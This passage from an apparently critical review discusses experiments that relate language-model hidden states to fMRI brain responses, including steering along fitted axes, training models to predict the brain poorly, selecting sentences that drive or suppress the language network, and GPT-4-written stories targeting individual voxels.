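The results partly carried over to other models. Ridge regression predicted the axes about as well from the hidden states of Qwen2-0.5B as from TinyLlama's. Steering along the frequency axis also had a significant effect in Qwen2-0.5B but not in GPT-2 (d = −0.03). Steering along an axis that separates function words such as "the" from content words had an effect in all three models, with effect sizes between 0.21 and 0.44. Andric treats this axis's match with word classes only as a sanity check, because part of speech was an input to the atlas.

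Some effects also had the wrong sign. At layer 4 of TinyLlama, a push along the frequency axis lowered the model's score on that axis (d = −0.85). Andric notes that the orientation of an axis is arbitrary, but this shouldn't by itself change the sign of the effect, because reversing an axis reverses both the push and the score.

The fMRI check was weak. It tested whether the text properties, not the axes, predicted fMRI responses to the stories. For frequency, the average size of the correlation was 0.082, against 0.073 expected by chance. This difference was significant assuming that the blood-oxygen response peaks after four seconds, but not assuming the usual six. Andric also found inconsistent results from person to person.

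### Training models to predict the brain badly

Researchers can also try to remove whatever a model shares with the brain, instead of adding a direction. Merlin and Toneva (2026) tried this in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* with BERT, GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama model. They used fMRI responses from eight people reading a Harry Potter chapter and six people reading 11 radio stories.

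They attached a linear layer to each model that learned to predict the brain responses from its hidden states. Training would normally adjust the rest of the model to help this layer. Merlin and Toneva reversed that adjustment, so the hidden states became less and less useful for predicting the brain. Meanwhile, they kept training the model to predict words. The quantity they used for training was

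0.1 × (word-prediction loss) + 10 × (brain loss)

where the brain loss is the negative of the squared correlation between predicted and actual responses, averaged over voxels. The very different weights partly make up for the different sizes of the two losses.

A control model went through the same training with the fMRI images in shuffled order, so there was no real link between text and brain to remove. Merlin and Toneva compared the two models only for people whose data had produced a significant drop in brain prediction without a significant difference in word prediction. For BERT and the Harry Potter chapter, six of the eight people met this condition.

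They then tested both models on more than 200 data sets covering grammar, meaning, reasoning and other aspects of language, counting a win when one model scored significantly better than the other. Overall, the control won significantly more often. The difference was also significant for BERT and Llama separately, with both sets of recordings. For GPT-2, it just missed significance with the Harry Potter chapter (p = 0.055). GPT-2 gave no consistent result with the radio stories, where the training had made the model worse at predicting brain responses for only three of the six people.

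Merlin and Toneva conclude that alignment with the brain is necessary for a model's linguistic competence. But a win counts the same regardless of the size of the gap, so the win rates don't measure how much ability the models lost. When they averaged over models and recordings, the control also won more often in each of the five areas of language, but none of these differences was significant by itself.

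The training could also have harmed the models in ways that have little to do with shared concepts. Hadidi and colleagues showed that brain responses to running text vary with word rate, sentence position and word frequency. Losing information about these properties can make a model worse at predicting the responses. It would also make the model do worse on several of the test data sets, which concern sentence length, readability and parts of speech.

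The shuffled control doesn't rule this out, because it accounts for the effects of extra training but does little to make the model discard anything useful. Merlin and Toneva could instead have trained a model to be bad at predicting artificial responses generated from word rate, position and frequency. If that model lost as much ability, the loss would not be specific to the brain.

The tests are also limited in what they can show. They train a small classifier on each model's hidden states and measure how well it can recover, for instance, a word's grammatical role. This shows what information can be recovered from the hidden states, but not how the model uses it. The comparison required the two models to predict words about equally well, so losing the match with the brain did little harm to word prediction. That check used held-out parts of the same chapter or stories, and the models may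 have differed more on other kinds of text.

Merlin and Toneva also trained models to predict the brain better, and these outperformed the control in every combination of model and recordings. This makes it harder to dismiss the first result as damage from the reversed training. However, these models outperformed the original models in most cases but not all, so part of their lead over the control may come from harm done by the control's own training.

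The benchmark includes tasks on the animacy of subjects and objects, but Merlin and Toneva don't single out the results for these. Those results also wouldn't isolate animacy, because the training targeted everything in the hidden states that predicts brain responses. A test of one direction would remove only the part of the hidden state that predicts the brain's response to animacy, then check whether the model still treats animals and tools differently in the text it generates.

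### Choosing sentences that raise or lower the brain response

To change the brain response, Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024) used a fitted model to choose what people would read, in *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*. Five people first read 1,000 varied six-word sentences in an fMRI scanner. The researchers averaged the response to each sentence over the left-hemisphere language network and over the five people to get one number per sentence. They then used ridge regression to predict this number from a hidden state of GPT-2 XL. On held-out sentences, the predictions correlated with the actual responses at 0.38, with a noise ceiling of 0.56.

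Tuckute and colleagues ran the model on about 1.8 million sentences from large text collections and picked the 250 with the highest predicted responses and the 250 with the lowest. The high set included "Turin loves me not, nor will", and the low set included "We were sitting on the couch". Three new people read these sentences mixed with the original 1,000. Compared with the originals, the response was 85.7% higher for the high set and 97.5% lower for the low set. In another four people, who read the sentences in blocks of one kind, the response was 12.9% higher for the high set and 56.6% lower for the low set.

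This is a harder test than predicting responses to held-out sentences from the same collection, because the model had to work for new people and for sentences more extreme than those it was fitted on. Over all 1,500 sentences, predicted and actual responses correlated at 0.43, and the researchers estimate that noise and differences between people would limit even a perfect model to 0.62. Because the sentences were presented in random order, it is also clear that they caused the differences in response.

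But the experiment controlled only the overall strength of the response. Sentences about animals and sentences about tools could activate different voxels and still produce the same average response, so a model could predict that average without distinguishing animals from tools. The fitted weights also define just one direction in the 1,600-dimensional space of GPT-2 XL's hidden states. Two sentences whose hidden states differ only at right angles to that direction have the same predicted response, even if they are about different things.

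To find out what this direction represents, Tuckute and colleagues compared the responses with 11 properties of the sentences. Responses were stronger for surprising sentences and for those people judged uncommon. They were also stronger for moderately grammatical sentences than for well-formed ones or near-random strings of words. These properties have more to do with how hard a sentence is to process than with what it is about.

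Sentences about places or physical objects produced weaker responses even after the researchers controlled for surprisal, which fits the negative weights that Lepori, Kay and Tuckute later found for scenes. Tuckute and colleagues point out that such sentences are also easy to picture, which may be why the responses were weaker. Whether a sentence was about other people's thoughts explained nothing beyond what surprisal already explained.

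Choosing sentences to change a brain response also can't show that people use that response to understand language. A new sentence changes both the brain activity and the reader's understanding, so we can't tell whether one depends on the other. Brain damage provides better evidence that people use the language network as a whole, because people with damage there have trouble with language. But such damage affects many concepts at once. Testing one concept would require directly changing the activity that goes with it, for example by stimulating a small area of the brain, and checking whether judgements about that concept change.

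### Writing stories for particular concepts

Later work aimed at much narrower targets. Antonello, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories in language*, started with encoding models of three people who had each listened to about 20 hours of stories. For a given voxel, they found the short phrases with the highest predicted responses and had GPT-4 summarise them in a few words, such as "food preparation". GPT-4 then wrote stories in which each paragraph focused on one of these descriptions, and the same three people read the stories in the scanner.

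Of 51 voxels tested, 41 responded more to their own paragraph than to the others. The average increase was 0.198 standard deviations, and Antonello and colleagues estimate that the maximum possible was about 0.4 to 0.7 for most voxels. They chose voxels that their models predicted well and for which two language models gave similar predictions, so the success rate would probably be lower for voxels in general. Unlike the experiment with driving sentences, this one did not test whether the models work for new people.

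The stories can also separate ideas that usually occur together. Antonello and colleagues studied three brain areas that respond to places. At first, stories written for one area also activated the other two, so the researchers wrote more selective stories, for example with place names but no directions. The retrosplenial cortex then responded selectively to place names, and the parahippocampal place area to "unappetizing foods". The story for the third area still activated all three, so Microsoft Research's *Understanding the brain with AI-driven explanations and experiments* overstates the result when it says all three were separated.

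"Unappetizing foods" is an odd description for an area known for its response to scenes. The description may be useful for activating this area without its neighbours but still explain poorly what the area does. Antonello and colleagues warn against treating their descriptions as unique. For example, one voxel's description was "birthdays", but they think it more likely responds to something broader, such as social gatherings. A model based on the single best yes-or-no question per voxel predicted responses only about half as well as the full model (average correlations of 0.056 and 0.104), so most voxels probably respond to more than one thing.

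Antonello and colleagues had less success in the language network. For five of its regions in two people, they found no story that raised the response in one region while keeping the others down. These regions may respond to the same things, as the researchers conclude, or the differences between them may be too fine for fMRI to detect or for stories written this way to bring out.

These experiments come much closer to testing a concept than those on overall response strength, but they test a verbal description rather than a direction inside a language model. GPT-4 wrote the food paragraphs from the words "food preparation", and a researcher could have written similar ones without any model. A strong response shows that the voxel is sensitive to food, whether or not a language model has a matching direction.

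Antonello and colleagues also fitted encoding models to the hidden states of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, then steered the model directly along the fitted weights as it wrote. They judged the resulting text using a separate encoding model's predictions instead of new scans. The predicted response rose for one person but not for the other, and even for that person the steered stories did worse than those written from verbal descriptions. This may again be because weights that predict a response well are not necessarily good for steering.

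A version of this experiment could test an animacy direction. Researchers would steer a model towards animals, and separately towards large things or along random directions, and have new participants read the generated text in a scanner. Before scanning, they would specify which pattern of voxels should respond to animacy. If only the text steered towards animals produced that pattern, the direction would have passed a test that a fitted regression can't provide, although ratings of the text's animacy might predict the same result.
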